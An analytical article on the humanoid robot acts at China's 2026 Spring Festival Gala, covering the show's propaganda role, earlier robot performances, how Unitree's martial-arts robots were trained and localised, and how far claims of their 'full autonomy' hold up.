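# The robots of China's 2026 Spring Festival Gala as a showcase for embodied intelligence

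## The gala, its broadcaster and the earlier robot acts

The Spring Festival Gala (*chunwan*) is a live variety show that China's state broadcaster has aired every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983. It mixes songs, dances, comedy and magic with official messages. Hundreds of millions of people have it on, typically while three generations of a family make dumplings in the same room. On 16 February 2026, humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body plan, performed several of the acts. They came from four Chinese companies: Unitree, MagicLab, Galbot and Noetix. Humanoid robots are the best-known example of what Chinese policymakers call embodied intelligence, meaning AI built into a machine that senses and acts in the physical world.

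Huang Yihe directed the first gala in a 600-square-metre studio with room for about 200 guests. He had no money for editing, so the show went out live, and viewers phoned in requests on four telephones in the studio. One of the songs, Li Guyi's "Hometown Love", was still officially banned, but the minister for radio and television, who was in the audience, let her sing it. The media scholar Ying Zhu, in an essay excerpted by CSI Today, calls that evening "rather apolitical entertainment" and contrasts it with the political theatre that came later.

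The gala took on political content as its audience grew. From the 1990s the producers regularly set aside segments for the past year's national achievements. In 2008 propaganda officials attended rehearsals, and the show included a segment on migrant workers on the recommendation of Premier Wen Jiabao. The 2015 edition had three comedy routines about Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. Since 2017 the producers have left out the once-customary pictures of Party leaders and given more time to economic development and national themes, roughly the slot that robots now fill.

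### Who runs it

China Media Group (CMG) produces the gala. The Communist Party created CMG in March 2018 by merging three state broadcasters: China Central Television (CCTV), China National Radio and China Radio International. The domestic television channels still use the CCTV name, and many people still call the show the "CCTV gala". CMG's international arm is China Global Television Network (CGTN). CCTV launched it on 31 December 2016, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Global Television Network (CGTN)*, and it became part of CMG in the merger. CGTN's *About Us* lists six channels: one each in English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, and one for documentaries. Because CGTN belongs to the gala's producer, its praise for the robot acts is not independent.

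CMG formally answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, but the Party's Central Propaganda Department directs it. The 2018 restructuring plan, translated in China Media Project's *When Reform Means Tighter Controls* (2018), lists CMG's first duty as "to propagate the theories, political line and policies of the Party". Official sources state this duty openly. China Daily's *深化党和国家机构改革方案* (2018), an official newspaper's report on the plan, gives it in English with the softer verb "publicize". CMG's president, Shen Haixiong, is also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department. State Media Monitor's *China Media Group*, a profile in an academic dataset on state media, reports that CMG has no independent board, no charter protecting editorial autonomy and no outside oversight. Public money covers more than half of the group's spending, though CCTV also sells a lot of advertising.

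### Reading a variety show for policy

Because of that chain of command, analysts treat the gala's running order as evidence of the Party's priorities. *New Year's Gala Celebrates Tech and International Outlook* (2025), published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes the show as the Party's annual message to the Chinese people and notes that the 2025 edition went through five closely scrutinised rehearsals. The Diplomat's *Americans, Robots, and More* (2025) likewise examines which messages the show promotes and which it leaves out. Linda Zhang's *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again* (2026) reviews the 2026 show, which had 49 segments and ran for more than four hours, and concludes that technology was its main theme.

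This kind of reading is more reliable for what appears on stage than for what is missing. In 2025 China Brief noted that ethnic minorities were nearly absent and suggested that the Party might be giving ethnic questions a lower priority or might feel more secure about them. A year later, according to Linda Zhang, children from all 55 official minorities walked down a runway in traditional dress. The space programme was prominent in 2025 and absent in 2026, but that hardly shows that the Party has lost interest in space. A theme that returns every year with more airtime, as robots have, is stronger evidence of the Party's priorities.

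In *A Study of Relationship Between Changes in the Ideologies of the Chinese Communist Party* (2024), Jiao sampled the gala every five years from 1983 to 2023, to match the five-yearly meetings at which the Party revises its doctrine. The sample contained 381 performances and about 40 hours of television. Jiao coded song lyrics and sketch dialogue phrase by phrase, grouped the codes into themes and compared the themes with the doctrine of each period. Love of country and appreciation of the Party appeared throughout. The treatment of work and the economy, territory and geopolitics, and the natural environment shifted with the leadership, and the last two themes became important after Xi took power in 2012.

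Jiao's method covers words but leaves out background music, stage design and the hosts' introductions, so it would capture little of a wordless robot dance. Feng (2016) is more useful here because *Promoting moral values through entertainment* distinguishes the moral values that a show articulates from those it embeds. Any values conveyed by a robot doing kung fu beside schoolchildren would be embedded.

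In *Heritage-making and value creation in China*, Xiaoling Zhang (2025) examines 41 years of galas and argues that the show has become a national tradition and helps define what counts as Chinese heritage, as official values move from socialism towards cultural nationalism. The producers' decision to have robots perform a folk dance in 2025 and martial arts in 2026 fits this argument, since a routine with no link to Chinese tradition would have shown off the motors just as well.

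*Big Dreams on the Small Screen* (Xiang, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the galas from 1983 to 2024, examines whether the gala's messages persuade viewers. Xiang borrows the philosopher Louis Althusser's idea of interpellation, in which ideology works by addressing people as members of a group until they recognise themselves in the address. The gala addresses its viewers as "Chinese brothers and sisters", but many leave it on as background noise, and "roasting" it online has become a pastime. Xiang concludes that viewers negotiate with the official message, and that treating the gala purely as indoctrination misses why people keep watching. The 2026 robot acts are therefore good evidence of what the producers wanted to convey but much weaker evidence of how viewers received it.

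The gala also has fewer spoken acts than it once did. Li, Yang and Yu (2026), in *No Cross-talk for the First Time in 43 Years!*, counted 17 in 1983 and six in 2026, when cross-talk, a traditional comic dialogue, disappeared from the programme. China Brief had already linked the decline of comedy under Xi to writers' growing fear of sensitive subjects, and noted that dance and music carry less risk. A dancing robot is a safe act to book because it won't improvise a joke about an official, but it is only a guess that the producers see it that way.

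### What "embodied intelligence" covers

The Chinese term for embodied intelligence, *jushen zhineng*, has moved quickly from laboratories into ordinary speech. Birbeck (2026), in *Beyond the cloud*, reports that a Chinese language magazine put it near the top of its list of defining phrases for 2025. China Electronics News' *从多个角度理解具身智能* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, states that the concept has no fully clear definition. In the most common one it gives, an agent such as a robot, drone or smart car interacts with its surroundings in real time through a physical body and combines perception, cognition, decision and action. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, add that such systems learn from their interactions. The body need not look human, and the Hangzhou government's *Embodied AI development advances across China* (2025) includes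 even wearable devices.

This broad definition covers skills that engineers work on separately. *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明*, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's explanatory note to a draft city plan, lists four tasks: perception through several senses, a "brain" model, a "cerebellum" model with a library of skills, and control of the robot's motion. Regrouping these into three abilities, all of which draw on perception, makes it easier to judge what a robot does on stage.

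*Moving the body* means balancing, walking, jumping and landing. The controller has to track the robot's joints, its tilt and its contact with the floor many times a second. This is difficult engineering, but on a flat floor with a fixed routine, the robot needs very little information about the rest of the world.

*Handling objects* involves things the robot does not control. A walnut rolls, a shirt folds differently each time, and a shard of glass slips if the grip is too loose. The robot has to find the object, judge how to hold it and correct its grip as it goes. Handling can still be routine, as when an arm on an assembly line picks up the same part from the same spot all day.

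A household robot would need to decide what to do in an unfamiliar setting, such as a kitchen where nobody has told it which cupboard holds the cups or what to do when a child runs in. This requires what engineers call generalisation, the ability to cope with places, objects and events that the robot has not met in training or rehearsal. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *具身智能发展趋势与展望*, treat adaptation and generalisation in an uncertain world as the point of embodied intelligence.

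A robot can have some of these abilities without the others. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a 2026 review from Tianjin University by Hao, Tang and Zheng, traces the field's main difficulties to the complexity of handling objects and the variety of settings that robots meet. It lists general reasoning and fast adaptation from few examples among the open problems. A backflip is not evidence of either ability. A live gala is also a poor place to look for generalisation, because its five rehearsals are meant to remove anything unfamiliar.

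### Robots on the gala before 2026

The robots of 2026 had predecessors going back a decade. In 2016 the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech supplied 540 small Alpha 1S humanoids, which danced in unison behind the singer Sun Nan. Swatman writes in *Watch 540 robots perform flawless record-breaking dance routine for Chinese TV show*, an article for Guinness World Records, that each robot was 398 millimetres tall and weighed about 1.5 kilograms, and that a team of 24 people set them up. The song, "Going to the Top", celebrated China's technological achievements, so the performance linked robots with national pride from the start. Swatman places the dance in Shenzhen with 26 drones overhead, while CIO's *Watch hundreds of robots and drones in an amazing choreographed dance* (2016) places it in Guangzhou with 29. Guangzhou is more likely, since it was one of that year's outside venues and Shenzhen was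 not.

UBTech returned to the gala with 24 robot dogs in 2018 and its Walker humanoid in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *The world's most watched TV show had dancing robots* describes six Walkers, each almost five feet tall and weighing 170 pounds, moving to the beat beside human dancers for two minutes.

The 2021 gala, which marked the Year of the Ox, featured robot oxen from two rival firms. Unitree dressed 24 of its four-legged A1 robots as oxen, and they danced in formation with the Hong Kong star Andy Lau and two other performers. Four heavier machines from UBTech danced in the same broadcast. According to People's Daily's *Ubtech unveils 4-legged ox robots at world's most watched TV show* (2021), each UBTech robot stood 83 centimetres tall, weighed 60 kilograms, had 16 joints, and could climb stairs and cross rough ground.

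In January 2025, an act called YangBOT made robots a talking point. The film director Zhang Yimou staged it with 16 of Unitree's H1 humanoids and 16 human dancers from a Xinjiang arts institute. They performed *yangge*, a folk dance of north-eastern China, with the robots in floral padded jackets. The robots twisted at the waist, kicked, changed formation and spun red handkerchiefs, which they also threw and got back. An H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, so keeping 16 of them upright among people was a real advance on an act with toy robots.

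The handkerchief trick relied mostly on hardware rather than dexterity. *Behind China's humanoid robot dance*, a CGTN report (Zhao, 2025), quotes Unitree's explanation that two motors at the end of the arm controlled the cloth. One kept it spinning and the other sent it out and pulled it back in, so no robot hand had to catch it. The robots found their places using laser SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a machine scans its surroundings to build a map and track its own position on it as it moves. Gaps in the stage floor caused trouble, and preparation took three months.

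Unitree called YangBOT the first large-scale humanoid performance to be "fully AI-driven and fully automated", in a statement reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's humanoid robots steal the show at the Spring Festival Gala*. It also said that its algorithms let the robots "understand" the music and adjust to it in real time. The automated changes of formation fit what is known about the positioning system. The claim about music is harder to accept on this evidence, because after three months of rehearsal, television viewers couldn't tell a robot that follows the music from one that replays a timed routine.

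These acts, from 2016 to 2025, all relied on body movement. *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, presents the 2026 line-up as broader.

Unitree Robotics returned for its third gala with WuBOT, a martial arts act with pupils of a kung fu school. Wang Xingxing founded the Hangzhou company in 2016, and it first sold four-legged robots. MagicLab, a robotics startup, had humanoids in the opening act, and six of them later appeared on stage with pop singers. Galbot, from Beijing, showed a robot cracking walnuts, picking up broken glass, folding clothes and skewering sausages. Xinhua credits the robot with "autonomous decision-making", which is a much larger claim than being able to do these tasks. Noetix Robotics, whose robot had come second in Beijing's 2025 robot half-marathon, supplied the machines for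 a comedy sketch, including a replica of an actress who had played a robot in a sketch 30 years earlier.

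## What the robots did on stage and how it was done

Unitree, MagicLab and Noetix put humanoids on stage during the live broadcast, while Galbot's robot appeared only in a short film. The live performances are stronger evidence of what the robots can do, because they could not be reshot.

MagicLab's robots came on first. TechNode (2026) describes a MagicBot Gen1 waving and making other simple gestures, and a MagicBot Z1 performing a continuous 360-degree rotation called the "Thomas 360". *春晚带热机器人消费市场 多家企业公布2026年目标* (Zheng, 2026) reports six Z1s and two Gen1s beside the singers, and more than 100 MagicLab robot dogs dressed as giant pandas at the gala's outside venue in Yibin.

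Noetix had only about 12 square metres of stage, because the cameras framed its comedy sketch tightly. Its robots did somersaults and cartwheels there and had to land on a fixed spot each time. According to Zheng, the company's engineers rebuilt the set in an unfinished factory building, down to the grid on the studio floor, and ran the routine hundreds of times. The smallest robot, Bumi, is 94 centimetres tall. To give it a childlike run, the engineers recorded children's movements and trained the robot to copy them, so that it lifts its arms only once it has picked up speed. The replica of the actress has 32 motors in its face, 12 of them around the mouth, to match its lips to its speech. Because the sketch was scripted, good lip movement does not show that the machine could hold a conversation.

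Unitree's WuBOT was the most athletic act. Its G1 robots, which have 29 joints and weigh about 35 kilograms each, vaulted tables, flipped repeatedly on one leg, ran two steps up a wall into a backflip, and sparred with kung fu pupils using staffs and nunchucks. A 1.8-metre H2 closed the act with a sword routine. A second H2 rode robot dogs through streets and alleys at the outside venue in Yiwu. Unitree's press release does not specify whether the Yiwu scene was live.

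### Galbot's film

Galbot's robot did far more with its hands than any robot on the live stage. Besides doing household chores, it took goods from a shelf and rolled walnuts in its left hand while passing water with its right. In *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026), a set of interviews for the state-run Global Times, Galbot's founder, Wang He, said that none of this was preprogrammed and that the robot made its decisions in real time. He pointed out that walnuts, broken glass and clothes present a new problem each time.

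This is a good argument for the walnuts. They are irregularly shaped and their contact with the fingers keeps changing, so a hand following a fixed sequence of movements would soon drop them. Luan Qing, a Galbot vice-president, said the company first trained the hand by trial and error in simulation. Another model then adjusts the force and angle of the fingers at high frequency, using feedback from the real hand. Some real-time control is therefore very likely.

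But the film doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. Luan says the walnuts appear in only one or two shots, and a viewer can't tell whether the hand works every time or needed fifty takes. Editing can also hide resets between tasks or a person steering the robot from out of frame. Nothing suggests that Galbot used a hidden operator, but the film can't rule one out. A robot can also adjust its grip in real time without choosing what to do next. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited in the same article, concluded shortly after the gala that the robots had shown major progress in hardware and whole-body control but that their real AI ability still needed verification, which seems right on the evidence of a film.

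### Mapping the stage and locating the robots

Nearly everything known about how WuBOT worked comes from Unitree's staff, mostly speaking to state media. Their account is fairly consistent but includes few numbers that an engineer could check.

Preparation began in November 2025. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in an interview on the night of the show that his team and the gala's directors had gone through martial arts techniques from around the world and kept a few dozen of the best moves. Selecting them, arranging the story and fine-tuning the actions took most of the time. Cheng published the interview in English in *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*

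More than a month before the first rehearsal, engineers surveyed the 600-square-metre stage and built a 3D model of it, according to CCTV's *Martial arts show at CMG Gala showcases China's cutting-edge robotic technologies* (2026). Like the 2025 dancers, each robot located itself with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and could match the readings to this model. Huanqiu's *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术* (2026) lists among the G1's equipment a lidar that scans along 128 lines at once.

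Lidar alone is not enough for acrobatics, because the scene spins during a flip and the software can lose track of the robot's position. Unitree's press release, *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), describes an algorithm that combines lidar data with readings from the robot's own body, such as its joint angles, hundreds of times a second. The software can use the body readings to estimate position until the lidar has a usable view again.

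Experiments on other G1s show why a stage act needs position data. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a G1 follow four recorded movement sequences lasting 13.5 to 32 seconds. When the controller had no information about the robot's position in the room, the robot finished an average of 1.15 metres from where it should have been. The average final error was 12 centimetres with lidar-based positioning and 6 centimetres with motion-capture cameras around the room.

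Even a small error in a robot's estimate of its position matters near an obstacle. In simulations for *OneSteer* (2026), a robot had to pass under a bar 1.25 metres high. It got through cleanly in 55% of attempts when its estimate was typically off by 3.7 centimetres, but in only 21% when the typical error was 11 centimetres. A table vault is a different movement, but the robot also has to put its hands and feet in the right place relative to the table.

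The gala stage also posed difficulties that a laboratory doesn't. Unitree mentioned frequent changes to the stage layout, performers who blocked the sensors' view, and props that got in the way, in a statement quoted in *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo* (Tao, 2026). Unitree's marketing chief told CCTV that the team had run many tests because electronic equipment in the studio could interfere with the robots' signals.

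### Learning a move in simulation

Wang Xingxing said that for the launched somersault his team ran hundreds of millions of simulations and then made adjustments on real robots. Unitree also mentions "pre-trained general control models". Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026), drawing on a technical post by Unitree, describes two of them. Engineers fine-tuned one for the show after it had been trained on many kinds of stunt, and the other was for running at high speed. Unitree has not said what these models were rewarded for or how often the robots fell during development.

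Research papers on the same robot describe how engineers usually do this. WuBOT's method was likely similar, but the papers do not cover its own software.

The usual method is called motion tracking. Engineers record a person's movement and convert it into joint angles that fit the robot's body. The resulting motion looks right but doesn't account for balance, so a robot that simply replayed it would fall over. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error in a physics simulator. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) did this for a Japanese festival dance taken from an ordinary video, training the controller on 2,048 simulated G1s at once. Fifty times a second, the controller read the robot's state and set a target angle for each of the 29 joints.

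At every step the simulator scores how closely the robot matches the recording. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, give a typical scoring formula. Wang Xingxing is one of the paper's co-authors, so it is probably as close as the public literature gets to Unitree's own practice. Leaving out the detail of the penalties, the reward is:

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-\|p\|^2/0.3^2} + 0.5\,e^{-\|\theta\|^2/0.4^2} + e^{-\|p_{b}\|^2/0.3^2} + e^{-\|\theta_{b}\|^2/0.4^2} + e^{-\|v\|^2/1.0^2} + e^{-\|\omega\|^2/3.14^2} - \text{penalties}$$

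Here *p* is the error in the torso's position, in metres, and *θ* the error in its orientation, in radians. The terms marked *b* measure the same errors for the other body parts, relative to the torso. The last two terms compare the speed and rotation of the body parts with the recording. The penalties discourage jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits and unwanted contacts.

Each term is largest when the error is zero and falls quickly as the error grows. For body position, an error of 10 centimetres gives 89% of the maximum, 30 centimetres gives 37%, and 60 centimetres gives about 2%. The controller therefore gets the most reward by staying close to the recording throughout, and a robot that falls gets almost none. The simulator also ends the attempt early if the torso, a hand or a foot is more than 25 centimetres too high or too low.

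Engineers vary the simulation to prepare the controller for a real floor. Wang and colleagues changed the ground friction, the delay before a command takes effect and the robot's centre of mass, and they shoved the simulated robot every one to three seconds. A controller trained this way follows a fixed routine but can recover from unplanned disturbances, and both facts matter for judging how autonomous the show was.

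Simulation still doesn't capture everything about a real robot, particularly its motors. A motor produces less torque the faster it turns, and a hard landing can push so much power back through the knees that the robot's electrical protection cuts in. Wang and colleagues added both effects to their training. A real G1 then attempted 24 difficult movements in 157 trials and succeeded in 91% of them. Flips worked 96% of the time and acrobatics 80%. Most failures happened on hard landings.

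Those results are very good for a laboratory, but they would not be good enough for a live show with two dozen robots. If 24 robots each do one flip with a 96% chance of success, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 24 land is only about 38%. For a 90% chance, each robot would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the laboratory used one controller for many extreme movements, while Unitree could tune each move for one stage. But the calculation suggests that much of the work went into reliability. A clean group routine on live television is therefore better evidence of engineering than a video of one robot doing the same flip.

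### Starting two dozen robots with one button

CCTV reports that an operator started the performance with a single button. From then on, according to the statement quoted by Tao, a central control station sent the robots their paths and sequence of movements. Each robot carried them out, monitored itself and returned to formation if it drifted.

Wang Xingxing said that each robot drifts slightly off its mark during intense moves, so the positioning system has to bring it back. Shehata's dancing robot, which did not correct its position against a map of the room, finished a continuous 9.7-minute routine about 1.5 metres from where it had started. Such drift would not matter much for a solo dancer, but it would with two dozen robots and a group of children on one stage.

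The sources disagree on several basic figures, including the number of G1s. Wang Xingxing, the person best placed to know, gave the most specific count, 24. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), an English account of his interview with CCTV, gives "more than twenty", which is consistent with that. Unitree's press release and CCTV both use "dozens", which sounds like more. The figure of 49 in some coverage comes from a separate video that Unitree shot a week later at Beijing's Temple of Heaven.

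Unitree gives the robots' maximum speed as 4 metres a second, while International Business Times' *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* (2026) gives up to 3 for the changes of formation. Both could be true if the robots ran below their limit on the night. Wang Xingxing also said that they moved roughly five to ten times faster than in 2025. If they moved at 4 metres a second, the 2025 robots would have moved at 0.4 to 0.8, a slow walk, which matches his description of that year's act.

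Reported figures for the precision of the robots' timing differ by up to a factor of a hundred. A Unitree employee told CGTN (2026) that the robots matched the music and the human performers to within 0.1 seconds. Wang Xingxing told CCTV that every movement was timed to a hundredth of a second. Unitree's technical staff told Chen and colleagues that the robots kept in step with each other to the millisecond.

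These differences matter at running speed. For a robot moving at 3 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second puts it 30 centimetres out of place, which is easily enough to spoil a formation or hit a child. An error of a hundredth of a second would displace it by 3 centimetres, and a millisecond by 3 millimetres.

The three figures probably describe different things. If every robot starts a tenth of a second late, the whole group is slightly behind the music, but the gaps between the robots stay the same. A delay disturbs the formation only if it differs between robots, and millisecond synchronisation would control those differences. Positioning errors can still put two robots several centimetres out of place, even if their clocks agree perfectly.

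The children could not be synchronised by a clock. Fu Liyuan, an 11-year-old pupil, described getting used to the robots in stages, first watching one from a distance, then performing in time with it a little way off, and then gradually moving closer. Unitree put soft padding on the robots' limbs to protect the children and soften impacts with the stage.

### The launcher, the sticks and the drunken falls

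The robots did their highest somersaults with the help of launchers that Unitree built to throw them into the air. Wang Xingxing compared the launchers to the equipment that people use for extreme stunts. He gave the height as two to three metres, while the company claimed a maximum of more than three in its press release.

The robots needed a launcher because their legs could hardly have supplied enough power for a 3-metre jump. To rise a height *h*, a body must leave the ground at a speed of √(2*gh*), which for 3 metres is √(2 × 9.81 × 3), or about 7.7 metres a second. A 35-kilogram robot reaching this speed by straightening its legs over 30 centimetres would have less than a tenth of a second to do so, and its legs would need to deliver about 14 kilowatts on average. Motor data published by Wang and colleagues imply that the hip, knee and ankle motors that straighten a standard G1's legs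 could supply less than 10 kilowatts in total, even if they all peaked at once. Unitree fitted stronger joint motors for the gala, but they were hardly strong enough to make up the difference.

The launcher doesn't help with the landing. A robot that falls 3 metres hits the floor at the same 7.7 metres a second and has to absorb the impact with its own legs. Hard landings caused most of the failures in Wang and colleagues' trials, so the landing is probably the more impressive half of the stunt. Unitree did not explain how it measured the height. If it measured to the top of the robot's head, the robot's body rose by less than 3 metres, and the takeoff and landing speeds were both lower.

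By August 2026 Unitree had a new robot, with legs 85 centimetres long, that could jump 2 metres from the ground without a launcher, according to a company video reported in Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). A jump that high requires a takeoff speed of about 6.3 metres a second.

The robots' hands were also new. The 2025 dancers didn't need working fingers because motors spun and retrieved their handkerchiefs, but in 2026 the G1s had to hold weapons. Wan Shanlin, who works in marketing at Unitree, told CCTV that in one move the robot's left hand holds a stick steady while the right hand grabs it, straightens it and grips it, all within a second. This is easier than catching a thrown stick because the left hand keeps the stick in place.

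Holding a weapon also affects balance. Shehata replaced his G1's stock hands, which weigh about 0.1 kilograms each, with hands of about 0.5 kilograms, and the robot could barely stay stable until he added the extra weight to the simulation. Unitree's technicians told Chen and colleagues that they had built physical models of the weapons and trained with them in simulation, so that the robots could respond to a weapon's movement and adjust their torque. For the scenes where a pupil pulled at a staff, CGTN credits "compliant control", which lets the arm give way a little under an outside force.

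In one mock duel, a robot collapsed and then sprang back to its feet. Wang Xingxing and the director Chi Yuhan both said the fall was part of the story, since a drunken boxer should look about to fall. Chi added that the idea came from rehearsal footage of a robot falling over. The move is still difficult, because the robot has to hit the floor without damage and get up unaided. The scripted fall also makes the broadcast harder to judge, since viewers can't be sure whether another stumble was an accident.

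### Was it "fully autonomous"?

Unitree's press release calls WuBOT "the world's first fully autonomous humanoid robot cluster martial arts performance". Live Science stated this as fact in its opening line, while International Business Times attributed it to the company. China Daily's *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala* reports a narrower claim by Wang Xingxing, who applied "fully autonomous" to the technology for controlling the group.

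The claim holds for some decisions but not others. Accounts from Unitree's staff and the director suggest that the decisions were divided roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which moves to perform, and in what order | Unitree's team and the gala's directors, before the show |
| Formations and the paths between them | Unitree's team and its group-control software, which sent them to the robots |
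| When to begin | A person pressing a button |
| When to fall over "drunk" | The directors, before the show |
| Where a robot was at each moment | The robot, from its lidar and body sensors |
| How to move each joint to stay upright | The robot's trained controller |
| How to get back into place after drifting | The robot, guided by its planned path |
| How far to give way when a pupil pulled on a staff | The robot's arm controller |

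The robots controlled how they carried out each movement, but people chose nearly all of the movements. An aircraft on autopilot is autonomous in much the same way, because it corrects for gusts but does not choose its destination. The claim that the robots were "fully autonomous" is plausible, and nothing in these accounts contradicts it, if it only means that nobody was steering them by remote control, but it is false if it suggests that they were choosing how to fight.

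Unitree staff told Tao that the robots in the Temple of Heaven video, which used the same group-control system, followed pre-programmed instructions without remote manual control. They added that a robot that landed badly after a flip could rebalance itself. The Week's *Humanoid robots stage martial arts show in Beijing* (2026) repeated the "pre-programmed" description for readers in India. "Pre-programmed" describes WuBOT better than "fully autonomous" does, provided that readers don't take it to mean that the robots replayed fixed motions without responding to feedback.

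CGTN says the table vaults showed that the robots could quickly judge their distance from obstacles and adjust their steps. That may be true, but the engineers had mapped the stage and planned the route, so a robot that tracked its own position could have cleared the table without detecting it. Moving the table half a metre without updating the robots' map or route would settle the question, but a live gala is not a suitable place for that test.

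The claims of "world firsts" also come from Unitree. Its press release lists the table vaulting, the launched somersault, the repeated one-legged flips, the wall-assisted backflip and a breakdancing spin of seven and a half rotations. CGTN printed the same list as fact, almost word for word. Unitree names no outside body that checked the claims.

Some of these claims are so specific that they are probably true but don't mean much. Few other teams are likely to have tried using a launcher to throw a humanoid into a somersault. The claim about the whole act is qualified by the phrase "with quick cluster movement", which distinguishes it from the slower group dance of 2025, for which Unitree had also claimed a first. MagicLab said its Thomas 360 was the first such move by a humanoid "of similar size". In the same month, Wang and colleagues reported tests in which a G1 performed a Thomas flare,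 an apparently related breakdancing move, so MagicLab's claim depends on which rotation and which size it means.

Anyone can see the improvement since 2025 by watching the two broadcasts side by side, without relying on any of these claims. The Standard's *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime* quotes Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, who called the one-year jump in performance "striking".

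### Flat, lit and rehearsed

Critics object that a stage suits robots unusually well. Geopolitechs lists its advantages: a flat floor with good grip, steady indoor air, bright lighting set up in advance, and a routine timed to the music. On this view, the robots follow a predetermined path and do not need to adapt to anything.

"Humanoid robots do not play back motion," as Shehata puts it, because a two-legged machine has to keep correcting its balance even when every step is known in advance. Unitree's robots also had to cope with blocked sensors, pupils who pulled at their weapons, and their own drift.

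The rest of the objection is sound, and Shehata's tests support it. His dancing robot could perform for almost ten minutes on a hard floor, but it fell over on a foam mat with every version of the controller he tried. The change of surface would be small for a person, but the controller's training had not included soft floors.

Rehearsal also helps. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a centre for embodied intelligence in Shenzhen, told Chen and colleagues that a controlled setting and repeated tuning can raise a performance's success rate. He said the gala mainly proved that robots can do these things, whereas an employer needs to know whether they are worth using for years. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, said in the same article that a robot in an unfamiliar home or shop would have to break a spoken instruction into steps as it went, rather than follow a prearranged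 sequence.

Liu (2026), in the Fudan University commentary *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, likewise credits the robots with a real advance in stability but still sees a gap in open settings. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026), a source outside China, similarly concludes that the performances mostly reflect progress in sensing, movement and learned locomotion, not a breakthrough in general reasoning.

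Wang Xingxing replies that stability has to come first. "Performances, running and martial arts are all about making robots more stable," he told CGTN, so that they can later do work that helps people. A robot that stays upright while running, flipping and sparring should be more dependable when it carries a box. He told Cheng that mobility was a "necessary prerequisite", and that Unitree would improve it before working on intelligence.

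This argument is reasonable for legged robots that work among people, since a humanoid that falls over is useless and possibly dangerous. It doesn't apply to all useful robots, because factory arms bolted to the floor have done profitable work for decades. Stability is also not enough on its own, since a perfectly stable robot could still be unable to find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Wang Xingxing accepts that last point. He told Cheng that a robot can work well if engineers program it for one particular environment. The gala stage was such an environment, but every home is different, and "we can't write a separate program for each home", he said. He expected robots to be used first for guided tours and in fairly fixed industrial settings. Large-scale household use was still at an early stage, he said, because the robots' "brain" was not general enough.

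## What the broadcast told viewers in China

The gala's comedy sketch, "Grandma's Favorite", showed a grandmother living with several household robots, although Wang Xingxing thought such robots were still at an early stage. The sketch lasted about 12 minutes and was the gala's first spoken act to feature humanoids, according to Chen and colleagues. The actress Cai Ming plays the grandmother, who scolds her grandson for not visiting and says she prefers the robot "grandsons" that have been looking after her in his place.

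Linda Zhang sees the sketch as a light-hearted way of acknowledging China's demographic problems. The old woman is lonely, and the robots offer her company more than care. *China-Spring Festival Gala/Robot Sketch* (2026), a description from CCTV's video agency CCTV+, mentions jokes, magic tricks and backflips. A frail person also needs help with washing, cooking and getting out of bed, which is much harder for a robot. Chen and colleagues accept that humanoids can't yet do housework and claim only that they provide basic emotional companionship. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2026) reported that Cai recorded all the robot grandsons' lines herself, so even the companionship on stage came partly from a person.

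In the 1996 sketch that this one refers back to, Cai played a robot wife that a bachelor had ordered. *最大维稳工具春晚* (2026), a critical essay in the Chinese-language newsletter luruihai, recalls that a programming fault made her attack him with judo, and that her gentler settings went wrong too. The audience in 1996 laughed at a machine that didn't work, but in the 2026 sketch the machines worked and the grandson was at fault. Xinhua nevertheless reads the sketch as affirming that human warmth is irreplaceable. That message is convenient for the government of an ageing country because it recommends robots for the elderly without excusing children who stay away.

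WuBOT conveyed its message about safety visually. More than 80 young martial artists took part, according to ICCSD's *Behind the Viral Human-Robot Martial Arts Performance* (2026), a digest of state-media reports on China Radio International's website. Reuters' *China's Spring Festival Gala features humanoid robots* noted that the robots waved swords, poles and nunchucks close to the children. Marina Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks the routines were designed to stress precise movement and safety.

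Unitree had padded the robots in this act and the pupils had got used to them in stages, so the act doesn't show that robots are generally safe around children, though a parent watching at home might well conclude that they are. The ICCSD digest calls the act the world's first "real-time human-robot martial competition", but the directors had scripted it down to the drunken fall.

Kung fu also made the robots look Chinese, which a plain backflip would not have done. At the outside venue in Yiwu, Unitree's H2 appeared as the Monkey King, the hero of the classic novel *Journey to the West*. Xinmin Evening News described this "cyber Great Sage" coming down from the sky, and Chen and colleagues presented the role as a way of carrying on traditional culture. The costume presented a new technology as a character viewers had known since childhood. The Monkey King is also a famous rebel, which fits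 poorly with the image of a safe machine, but the coverage focuses on his entrance rather than his rebellion against Heaven.

Yiwu is a centre of manufacturing and online trade. Linda Zhang notes that the announcers recited manufacturing statistics and encouraged viewers to spend more, in line with government efforts to raise consumption.

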